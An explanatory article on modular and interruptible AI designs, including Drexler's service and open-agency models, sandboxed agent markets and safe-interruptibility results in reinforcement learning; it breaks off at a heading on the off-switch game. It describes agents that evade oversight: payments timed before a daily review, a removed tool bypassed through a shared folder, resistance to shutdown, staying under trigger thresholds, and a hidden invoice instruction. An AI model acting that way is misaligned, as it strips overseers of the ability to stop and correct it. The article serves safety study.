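# Modular and interruptible AI architectures: how they work, what they promise for safety and what remains unproven

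## What "modular" and "interruptible" mean for an AI system

A modular AI system consists of parts that exchange information only through defined interfaces, so that people can halt, remove or replace one part while the rest keeps working. An interruptible AI system is one that people can pause, override or stop from outside. Proposals for AI safety often combine the two properties, because people can stop a part on its own only if they can separate it from the rest. However, a system can have either property without the other. For example, a single large program with an off switch is interruptible but not modular.

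An office assistant might have four parts. A language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, reads requests and writes replies. A document search finds passages in the company's files. A planner breaks each request into steps and decides which part acts next. A payment tool sends money from the company's account. Each part is a module if it interacts with the others only through an interface, an agreed format for what passes between them. The payment tool's interface might be a record with three fields: payee, amount and invoice number. The planner can affect the tool only by filling in those fields. The company could also switch to another bank's tool that accepts the same record.

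Fixed interfaces have a proven benefit for one class of systems. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, studied controllers that choose an action from the current input alone, such as the behaviour trees common in robotics and video games. They defined a module as a group of decision points with one fixed interface to everything outside it, and proved that changing a whole module has no greater knock-on effects than changing a single action. An engineer who alters one module therefore needs to verify only that module again. The proof covers decision graphs without memory. An office assistant's language model is very different, because its interface is text, and a sentence can carry almost anything, including an instruction to another part of the system.

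### Where the parts get their behaviour

Programmers wrote the payment tool line by line. The language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each signal inside the network affects the next. A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights by gradient descent. It measures the model's error L on some examples, works out how L would change if each weight w rose slightly, and moves each w a small step in the direction that lowers L. In symbols, w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η controls the step size. The computer repeats this many times.

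Reinforcement learning uses the same method to train a system to act. A policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that turns what the system has observed into its next action. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. After the system acts, the training program computes the reward and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. If the company gives one point for each completed request, the policy will shift towards whatever completes requests, including methods nobody intended.

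Developers can train the parts one at a time or all together. End-to-end training adjusts all the trainable parts at once to improve one final score. Suppose the planner and the document search both contain neural networks, and the developer trains them end to end on completed requests. The score doesn't reward keeping their jobs separate, so the planner may come to depend on quirks in how the search ranks its results, which engineers call co-adaptation. Replacing the search engine with a better one may then make the assistant worse.

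### Four tests of interruptibility

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with real effects. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, defines an agent as interruptible if operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with these controls. In practice, this demanding definition breaks down into four tests: how long a stop takes, whether the system halts in a safe state, whether it can resume, and whether the prospect of a stop changes its behaviour.

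Stop time is the time between the operator's signal and the system's last effect on the world. A controlling program can cut off the language model between two pieces of text, in well under a second. But once the assistant has sent a transfer to the bank, stopping it takes as long as the bank needs to recall it, and the bank may never be able to. Each part of the assistant therefore has its own stop time, and the one that matters is that of the slowest part that can do harm.

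A fast stop can still do damage. If the halt lands after the bank has sent the money but before the assistant has marked the invoice as paid, the next run will pay it again. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay halted without causing harm. Here a designer has to create one, for instance by making the transfer and the bookkeeping entry a single unit that the tool either completes or undoes. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle actions into chunks that people can reverse together. They also hold whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting an agent's effects where necessary, as well as halting it. Some systems, such as an airliner at cruising height, have hardly any safe state to halt in.

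Whether the assistant can resume depends on what it saved. A checkpoint is a stored copy of its memory and progress from a time when it was working properly, and operators can resume from that point. Without one, a stop may lose half a day's work, so staff will hesitate to use it. Partial stops reduce the disruption further. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, sets out a "containment ladder" that starts by limiting how often an agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. In the office, the lowest rung might be a cap of one payment an hour while someone looks into an odd invoice. The EU's AI Act mentions a plain "stop" button for high-risk systems, which gives operators less fine-grained control than a ladder does.

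An operator can check all of this by pressing the button and watching, but that won't show whether the prospect of a stop changes what the system does beforehand. Suppose a finance manager reviews payments at five o'clock each day and often halts the assistant. A policy trained on completed requests could come to send every payment at half past four. Nobody would have tampered with the button, and it would still work in every drill. Bengio and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals, and they advise developers to build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, under the control of the surrounding system. That protects the button but doesn't prevent the early payments. To find those, an evaluator has to compare the assistant's behaviour when a stop is likely and when it is not, and the comparison means little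 if the system can tell that it is being tested.

### Retained function, and why it is only half the measure

The natural way to find out whether a part is separable is to take it out and see what still works. For a part S, retained function is

R(S) = performance without S ÷ performance of the full system.

An R(S) of 1 means the system lost nothing measurable, and an R(S) of 0 means it lost everything. In a hypothetical test, the company gives its assistant 200 requests: 120 questions about documents, 50 scheduling tasks and 30 payments. The full system completes 160. The company then removes the payment tool. The table shows two possible results.

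| Requests completed | Full system | Payment tool removed, case A | Payment tool removed, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions (120) | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Scheduling (50) | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Payments (30) | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Total (200) | 160 | 134 | 146 |
| R(S) | 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In case A the assistant keeps 84% of its performance. Nearly all the loss is in payments, as it should be, and the two lost scheduling tasks needed a booking deposit. Outside payments, the assistant completes 134 of the 136 requests it completed before, a retained function (R) of 0.99. By that standard the payment tool is well separated. The language model is not, because without it the assistant cannot read a request and R falls to about 0.

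Case B has the higher score but is a much worse result, because half the payments still go out. Perhaps the planner found that it could save payment orders in a shared folder, where the accounting software collects them every night. Removing the payment tool has failed to stop the assistant from spending money, yet R(S) taken over all requests is higher as a result. Besides retained function, safety therefore requires that removing S actually removes what S did. The two need separate scores, one for tasks that do not belong to S, which should stay near 1, and one for tasks that do, which should fall to near 0.

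Neuroscientists have long looked for a similar pattern, called a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use this pattern to test whether a neural network is modular. Their scoring counts unintended damage to other functions as well as the intended loss.

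Even a good pair of figures can mislead when the tester removes only one part at a time. If the assistant had two document searches that could each replace the other, removing either one would not hurt performance, and R would make both look unimportant. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes the same weakness in studies of brain injury, where single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can give a wrong picture of cause. The remedy is to let S stand for sets of parts and test combinations, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

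### Structure on paper and function in use

The four boxes in the diagram of the office assistant show structural modularity, a separation in the design through distinct programs, distinct weights, or few connections between groups of neurons. Mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks, are also structurally modular. Functional modularity is a separation in what the parts do, so that removing one part removes its function and little else. Case B has structural but not functional modularity. Experiments suggest that structural modularity does not by itself produce functional modularity.

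Béna and Goodman studied the question in about the simplest network where it makes sense. It had two modules of 25 neurons, each of which saw its own image of a handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its digit, and beyond that the modules needed to share only about one bit of information, which was whether the two digits were both odd or both even. The experiment varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active. The usual score of structural modularity is Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), which runs from 0 for full cross-connection to 0.5 for none. After training, they measured how far each module had specialised, using tests that included removing a module and measuring how much information about each digit was lost. The modules specialised only weakly even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are active, and specialisation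 rose sharply only near the maximum Q. It was stronger when the modules were small, when connections between them were scarce, and when the two digits were statistically independent. Large language models have far more neurons, which is discouraging, but a network of 50 neurons is weak evidence about them.

The reverse combination also exists. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a state from one moment to the next, on eleven small cognitive tasks, then tried to separate two tasks that share no computation. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specialised for each task produced no double dissociation, with an index of 0.00. The researchers then learned a transformation that mixes the activity of all the neurons into new coordinates, set one task's coordinates to zero at every time step, and transformed the result back. The index rose to 0.47. Networks of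 another type, whose neurons do specialise, scored between 0.59 and 0.73. The two functions were therefore partly separable in the first type of network, along directions that involve the whole population of neurons.

For the pretrained language models in the same paper, the main test was whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its meaning in one set of coordinates and its grammar in the other. This is weaker evidence than switching a function off would be. This kind of separation is also awkward for anyone who wants a removable part, because it exists only as a matrix that somebody must first find and then apply at every step of the computation.

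### Coupling

The damage caused by removing a part and the time an operator has to stop the system both depend on coupling, which is how strongly and quickly a change in one part affects another. This sense of coupling comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who took up the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes a tightly coupled system as one in which processes cannot wait, steps come in a fixed order, only one route leads to the goal, and there is little slack. Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers planned them. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay and reordering, and people can often improvise substitutes. If the office assistant's payments settle the instant the planner fills in the record, the planner and the bank account are tightly coupled. Holding every payment in a queue overnight loosens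 the coupling without changing any other part.

Perrow paired coupling with interactive complexity, meaning interactions between parts that nobody planned or expected. In one of his cases, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The ship's plans showed no connection between the tank and the engine room. Similarly, the shared folder in case B is a connection that appears in none of the interfaces the assistant's designers drew.

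Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that no one can prevent, and that some of these systems should not exist. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think he is too pessimistic because designers can reduce the coupling. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, restricts how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and keeps enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow himself allowed that modules help. His later essay, *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), describes a network of modules as a way to plan for some parts failing, keep those failures from cascading, and let engineers test each part independently.

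### Three forms of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is any process that favours higher-scoring systems, and a boundary between parts usually lowers a system's score. The pressure on an AI system takes three forms: training, goal pursuit and competition.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the training score. If a little leakage between the search module and the planner raises that score by helping the system complete more requests, training will tend to produce it.

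Goal pursuit happens after training, while the system is in use and its weights may not change. An assistant asked to pay an invoice but given no payment tool may look for another way to pay it, as in case B. A more capable planner will find more such ways, so a boundary that held for one language model may fail when the company installs the next one.

Competition puts pressure on developers and their customers to weaken boundaries. Dulac and colleagues observe that engineers build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently, even though simpler, decoupled designs can usually meet the same basic goals. An assistant that holds payments overnight seems slower than a rival that doesn't. Customers also weaken boundaries. Bengio and colleagues report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, both identify approval fatigue as a weakness of human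 oversight, because people who see many confirmation prompts start to approve them without reading. Perrow gives an example from finance. American law separated commercial from investment banking after the Great Depression, then allowed both in the same firm in 1999. He writes that the riskier and more profitable investment business prevailed inside the combined firms.

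## Proposals to build AI from separate, stoppable parts

Much early work on AI risk imagined a single agent that improves itself, plans in private and acts on its own goals. Researchers who favour modular designs hope to get the same useful work from many smaller parts that people can inspect, stop and replace.

### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019) set out the idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, would be built as a single agent with open-ended goals and the ability to rewrite itself. He argued that nobody needs such an agent, because people value AI for the tasks it performs. Developers could instead meet demand with a growing stock of services, each built for a bounded task such as translating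 a text or designing a circuit. High-level services would call on narrower ones. Building new services would itself be a service, so the stock could expand until it covered nearly every task. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

Translation was his favourite example. A translation system takes in text and returns text. It may need to know about law, sport and chemistry to do this well, but its job ends when it returns the translation. The task and the permitted output limit what such a part does, however broad its knowledge is.

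Drexler's model also separates development from use. A deployed service doesn't modify itself. Instead, developers pool data from many running copies, train a better version centrally, test it and release it. They can also restrict what information a service receives, compress it into a smaller model that holds less, or restart it from a checkpoint so that it loses what it picked up in use. Control therefore lies with the developers and the clients who commission the work. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He made an exception for fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading, where competition favours direct AI control but people have the least time to stop a system.

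He meant the proposal both to describe how AI was developing and to advise developers. The description has proved only partly accurate. In 2019 he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, but developers have since trained large language models in roughly that way. Companies do surround these models with tools and ordinary software, as he expected, but the models themselves are far more general than a translation service. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that people could use the services to build such an agent, and that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it.

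### Open agency

Critics argue that the services model faces a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single unified agent. In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler accepted powerful parts and separated them by role instead.

In an open agency, people supply a goal as a prompt, and several models generate competing plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and most are discarded. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game. He intends open agencies for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already divide the work this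 way.

This arrangement is meant to keep people from facing one powerful and possibly deceptive agent whose plans they cannot read and whose goals they had a single chance to set. An open agency gives them more opportunities to intervene, because they can reject a plan before anything happens, halt the work between steps, or refuse to renew a budget.

Dividing a system into roles does not limit what the models in those roles can do. Drexler says that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles, and has since argued that language models readily play diverse roles. A planner and its critic might then be two copies of the same network. In his 2019 report, Drexler listed conditions that make collusion between AI systems fragile: many participants, different training histories, opposed objectives, no memory of earlier decisions, and a setup in which a single defector can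 expose the rest. These conditions are a plausible defence against deliberate collusion but a weaker one against shared error, because two models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake without coordinating.

A commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* also pointed out that developers could give a single agent a time limit, a budget and a human gatekeeper too, so these safeguards are not by themselves a reason to prefer separate parts. The same commenter argued that to get evidence that a written plan is not deceptive, people would need to examine the activity inside the network as it produced the plan, not just the plan itself.

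Another reader calculated that picking one plan out of N gives the system only log₂ N bits of information about what people want. Even a choice among four billion plans supplies only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes. Almost all of a plan's content therefore comes from the model that wrote it. The reader suggested repeated feedback instead, which could convey one bit for every pair of plans that people compare. The calculation weakens the claim that selection steers the system towards what people want. People can still veto a dangerous plan if they recognise the danger, because rejecting it takes only one bit.

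### Just-in-time assembly

Another proposal is to assemble an AI system's parts only when they are needed, as factories do in just-in-time manufacturing. In nuclear fuel production, this practice also improves safety, because a plant that keeps little enriched uranium on hand is less likely to gather a critical mass by accident. The proposal applies Perrow's account of accidents to AI, on the grounds that parts that spend less time together have fewer chances to interact in unplanned ways.

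A part might be a module made of a specialised set of weights. A routing program loads the modules a task needs, runs them, then removes them or resets them to their original state. Developers can already do this on a small scale with low-rank adaptation, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a small set of weights that they can swap in and out. For a long project, operators would let a model do a set amount of work, reset its memory and weights, perhaps retrain some of it, and hand the unfinished project to the new version.

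This design mainly addresses the danger of a model following a long plan of its own. To carry out such a plan, the model has to act, wait for a response and act again, and a reset may come before the next step. Operators can stop the model, as in the other designs, but here stopping is routine, so nobody has to notice a problem first. Microsoft did something similar in 2023 when it limited Bing chatbot sessions to five turns after the chatbot had threatened users in long conversations.

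Resets can fail in two ways. Anything passed from one version to the next, such as notes or half-written code, can carry a plan across the reset, as the shared folder carried payment orders in the office assistant. And if the weights make a model tend towards a certain plan, restoring the same weights restores that tendency. Retraining might remove it, but frequent retraining is expensive, so the proposal favours replacing small modules rather than whole models.

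### Sandboxed markets of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead describe a danger that comes from the separate parts in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. None of them could have produced the report alone. They suggest that general intelligence might first appear this way, as a "patchwork AGI" spread over many agents, and that people might not recognise it straight away.

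Their remedy is to make the agents trade with one another inside a sandbox, a closed environment where people define, monitor and gate every channel to the outside. Each agent also runs in its own sandbox. Firewalls divide the market into compartments, so an agent that executes code cannot directly call one that has access to data and must go through a slow, monitored gateway.

Authorised overseers can stop a single action or a whole agent, and Tomašev and colleagues would give the same power to some automated safety systems, which react faster than people. A stop must also reach work that the agent has delegated. Suppose the office assistant's planner hires an outside agent to chase a late invoice, and that agent hires another to draft a legal letter. Halting the planner leaves both running unless the market keeps a reliable record of which agent hired which.

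The market also has circuit breakers, automatic safeguards like those on stock exchanges. One might trip when transactions between agents suddenly rise or when a group of agents takes an unusual share of the computing power. The mildest response raises the price of transactions or limits how often one agent can make requests, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity. Overseers then work out what happened and contain it if necessary before full operation resumes. If they conclude a stop was unwarranted, a safe resumption procedure lets the interrupted agent continue.

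Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The market has economic value only because it affects the real world, and every channel through which it does so could let something dangerous out. Agents could produce more requests than people can check. Safety checks add cost and delay, so careless agents may undercut careful ones; they suggest a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more. A powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central controls and switch off the protections. They also say that many of the measures are not yet fully developed in practice, so their framework is a research agenda and not evidence that such a market would be safe.

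### Four separate promises

Supporters of these designs promise that faults will stay contained, that stops will cause little disruption, and that people will be able to repair and test parts separately. A design can provide some of these benefits without the others. The office assistant's language model, for example, is easy to replace with any other that reads and writes text, but stopping it stops the whole assistant.

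Containment means that a fault in one part doesn't damage the others. Firewalls between compartments help, but parts can still harm one another through shared resources. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate summaries, which makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. They propose a fee that rises with the amount of duplication.

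Stopping one part of a system causes little disruption if the rest keeps working and the halted part can restart without much trouble. Low disruption doesn't mean the stop achieved containment, however. In case B of the office test, removing the payment tool caused the company very little disruption, but half the payments still went out.

Separate repair requires that a corrected part fits the parts around it. Drexler's central upgrades depend on this, and co-adaptation can prevent it.

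Drexler argues that testing components separately can make the results easier to interpret. Developers can test a model that predicts human approval by itself, on many kinds of examples. If the same ability were part of an agent with its own goals, a good result would be ambiguous, because the agent might have an incentive to deceive its testers.

### When a stop is worth its cost

The value of cheap stops is easy to calculate. Suppose an operator sees a warning and puts the probability that the system is about to cause harm at p. The harm would cost H. Stopping costs C, in lost business and restart work, whether or not the warning was right. Leaving the system on has an expected cost of pH, so a stop that would avert all the harm is worthwhile when pH exceeds C, that is, when

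p > C/H.

Let H be $20 million. If the operator can only halt the whole service, at a cost of $2 million, the threshold is 10%. If halting one part costs $100,000 and works equally well, the threshold falls to 0.5%. An operator who thinks a warning has a 4% chance of being right should therefore halt the part if that is possible, but should not halt the whole service.

Stopping one part may avert only a fraction a of the harm. The expected cost of doing so is then C + (1 − a)pH, and the threshold rises to C/(aH). If a is one half, the threshold is 1%, still a tenth of the threshold for stopping the whole service. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in this case.

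| Probability of harm | Leave running | Stop the part (averts half) | Stop the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $60,000 | $130,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 4% | $800,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 25% | $5,000,000 | $2,600,000 | $2,000,000 |

The part stop is the cheapest choice when the probability of harm is between 1% and 19%, and above 19% the operator should halt everything. Without the part stop, halting everything would be worthwhile from 10%, so having it makes the operator wait for a higher probability before shutting down the service. Waiting is sensible only if the estimate of a, the share of harm that the part stop averts, is right. Suppose the operator believes that the part stop averts half the harm when it really averts a tenth. At a probability of 15%, the operator would estimate its expected cost at $1.6 million, but the true figure is $2.8 million, which is more than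 shutting down the service would cost.

The probability is the least reliable number in the calculation. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance of disaster from a 0.7% chance, so a threshold of 0.5% in practice means stopping on slight suspicion. Most such stops will be false alarms, and twenty of them cost as much as one shutdown of the whole service. Safe resumption therefore matters, because C includes the cost of restarting. The agents may also adapt to the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed trigger, and recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret.

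### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

Testing each part separately does not show that the combined system is safe. Suppose the office assistant's document search passes its test because it returns files accurately, the planner because it follows instructions, and the payment tool because it makes payments exactly as recorded. A fraudster then sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The search returns the invoice accurately, the planner follows the hidden instruction and the tool pays the fraudster, even though each part has done what it was tested to do.

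This failure can occur without an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by observing the market. Testing one such algorithm alone could not reveal this, because the behaviour arises only when several interact. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* made the general point with human examples, such as corporations that do harm even though their staff are good people. Drexler accepts this point and calls for more study of how coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

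Proponents reply that they never meant to rely on component tests alone. Drexler argues that developers can test both the parts of a structured system and the whole, and can use other AI systems to attack and criticise the result. Tomašev and colleagues want such attacks to target whole groups of agents, with continuous monitoring afterwards, because tests will not catch every new behaviour. They add that a single large model has the same problem because its internal processes also interact. Those interactions happen inside a network that people cannot easily read, whereas overseers can log, slow down or block a message between two agents.

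The reply is a good argument that separate parts are easier to watch, as long as the messages mean what they appear to mean and there aren't too many to check. But it doesn't show that testing each part alone is enough. If safety depends on the combination, people need to test the combination again whenever they replace a part, so repairs take more work than one would expect from the diagram. Tomašev and colleagues allow for some of this work. When red-teamers working for the overseers find a weakness, they propose halting the agents' interactions, if necessary, for long enough to install the fix and recertify the participating agents.

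## How being interrupted changes what a system learns and prefers

When people can easily stop part of a system, they will stop it often, and a system that is still learning will learn from those stops. The office assistant that began sending its payments just before the manager's daily review had learned this way. Researchers have looked for learning rules that keep systems from picking up such habits, and have also asked what beliefs or goals a system that plans ahead would need in order to leave its off switch alone.

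### Interruptions as forced actions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted the boxes carried in and intervened only to keep the robot dry.

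Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. To the learning algorithm, rain followed by a shutdown looks like a fact about the world. A forced action looks like something the robot chose. The scheme has three components:

- I(h), the initiation function, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the history h so far calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has sent a signed stop message or the robot has reached the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
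- θ_t is the probability, at time step t, that the robot obeys when I(h) is 1.
- π_INT, the interruption policy, determines what the robot does during an interruption, such as braking or backing away.

If π is the robot's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

θ_t·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t·I(h))·π(a|h).

A robot that people interrupt every time it enters a certain room never finds out what it could do there, so it can't learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ_t, the probability that the robot obeys the stop signal, start below 1 and require it to rise towards 1.

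"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a policy safely interruptible if any bias from the interruptions disappears in the long run. The formal test takes a robot that has been interrupted in the past and assumes that nobody will interrupt it again from time t on. It compares V*, the value of the best possible policy from that point, with V, the value of the policy the robot has learned. Three terms describe the interruptions: I determines when they are triggered, π_INT is the policy the robot follows during them, and θ_t is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. The learned policy passes if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence θ_t that rises to 1 makes the gap V* − V shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. In either version, the robot should end up acting as if it will never be interrupted again.

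### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learner meets this definition can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes the update

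Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target in square brackets, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot can take a corridor to a junction, where its best action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator interrupts it at the junction and forces an action worth 0. A detour that avoids the junction is worth 7. For simplicity, r = 0 and γ = 1.

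| Method | Target without interruption | Target with interruption | Average | Route it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 5 | Detour |
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | Corridor |
| Safe Sarsa | 10 | 10 | 10 | Corridor |

Sarsa's target uses the value of the forced action, so its estimate for the corridor settles around 5 and the robot takes the detour. With α = 0.1, one interruption lowers an estimate of 10 to 9, and four in a row lower it to about 6.6, which is already below the value of the detour. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action at the junction, whatever the operator forced, so its estimate stays at 10. Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modification of Sarsa, computes the target with an action a′ drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action, so its estimate is also 10 once the robot has stopped exploring at random.

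A Q-learner also has no incentive to disable the stop button. Its estimate for the corridor is 10 with or without the button, so any effort to disable it would be a loss.

The Q-learner earns less reward because of this immunity. It keeps using the corridor and collects 5 per trip on average, while Sarsa takes the detour and collects 7. Orseau and Armstrong prove more generally that the policy that earns the most under interruptions is not always safely interruptible. A developer who compares the two learners by their reward under interruption will therefore choose Sarsa, so competition favors the less safe learner here.

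### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. It also assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often despite interruptions, so θ_t has to rise slowly. One schedule that works in the proof is θ_t = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1. If c = 1, the learner still ignores about 7% of stop signals after a million steps, which is too many for a tool that sends money. A smaller c reduces the figure, and the schedule allows for the worst case, in which operators try to interrupt at every step.

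The result also holds only in the limit of infinite training. After any finite amount, the policy may still be biased, and the theorem puts no bound on how much. Developers can avoid the problem by adding the stop mechanism only after training, when the policy no longer learns. Drexler's proposal to keep deployed services from modifying themselves would also avoid it, as long as developers don't use records of interrupted runs in the next round of training.

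How the operator stops the system also affects what it learns. In the corridor example, the operator replaced one action, and the robot still had a next state in which the best action was worth 10. Suppose the operator instead cuts the power, ending the episode. Q-learning then has no next state to take a maximum over, so its standard update uses 0 instead. Half its targets are 10 and half are 0, so its estimate falls to 5 and it takes the detour, as Sarsa did. Most people picture an off switch as ending the run, and the guarantee doesn't cover that kind of stop unless the learning algorithm handles it separately.

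An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it won't prepare for a stop by, for example, saving its work or finishing the bookkeeping entry for a payment. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night. They think it may need a completely different solution, because the agent should both accept the stop and arrange its tasks so that the stop does little damage.

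An adversary who can put the agent in danger creates another difficulty. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) show that designers must then trade off the probability that the agent ends up with the optimal policy against the probability that it escapes the danger.

### Several learners at once

Interrupting one system can change what another learns. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but is afraid to when Bob's car is right behind him. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely, despite the small penalty. Adam's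 brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them even when the road is covered in snow. Making each car's learning algorithm safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, called dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that agents keep exploring every combination of states and actions, and that interruptions not affect how an agent updates its estimates from a given state and set of actions. The definition doesn't mention an optimal policy, because learners that adapt to one another may never converge on one.

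Whether agents can meet this requirement depends on what they observe. Suppose the office assistant's planner learns from experience, and preparing a payment is worth 10 when the payment tool acts and 0 when an operator has stopped it. If operators stop the tool half the time, a planner that records only its own actions will value preparing a payment at 5, the average, and may learn to avoid payments because people keep stopping a different part of the system. A planner that also records what the tool did will learn a separate value for each case, 10 and 0, and more frequent stops will change neither.

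El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for safe interruptibility in learners that observe everyone's actions, and Q-learning's update rule satisfies them. Learners that see only their own actions can fail to be safely interruptible even in a game with a single state. They can succeed if they receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs and discard the affected observations. In a modular system, a stopped part should therefore report the stop to every other part that is learning.

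The proofs apply to agents that store their estimates in a table. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, pointed out that most applications need function approximators such as neural networks, and asked what prevents the analysis from covering them.

### What carries over to language models

Language models don't store a table of values. Reinforcement learning for them generally adjusts the weights directly, by methods called policy gradients. In the simplest version, the model takes action a in situation s, the episode ends with total reward R, and the training program makes the update

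w ← w + η·(R − b)·∂ log π(a|s)/∂w,

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. R is the reward the model actually collected, including the effect of any interruption, so the method has the same weakness as Sarsa. In the corridor example, let p be the probability that the policy chooses the corridor. Its expected reward with interruptions is 5p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 2p, so training pushes p towards 0. Without interruptions it would be 10p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 3p, and training would push p towards 1.

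Developers could delete interrupted episodes from the training data. This works in the corridor, where every remaining trip is worth 10, but it can bias what a system learns when operators stop it for a reason, as they usually do. Suppose a risky shortcut earns 10 when it succeeds and −10 when it fails, and an attentive operator halts every attempt that is about to fail. Deletion leaves only the successes, so the model learns that the shortcut is always worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The pruning that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose avoids this bias in their setting, where they prove that the remaining observations follow the same probabilities as if nobody had interrupted.

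Another option is to credit an interrupted episode with the reward it would probably have earned. Armstrong suggested compensation of this kind in 2015. It depends on an accurate estimate, because too low a credit still leaves the model a reason to avoid interruptions, and too high a credit gives it a reason to provoke them.

The account of how learners come to avoid being stopped therefore applies to language models, but the guarantee for Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily gain the same property. Even without being interrupted in training, a language model may be able to infer from what it knows about off switches that an interruption would prevent it from finishing a task. A better update rule would not prevent that inference.

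### The off-switch game

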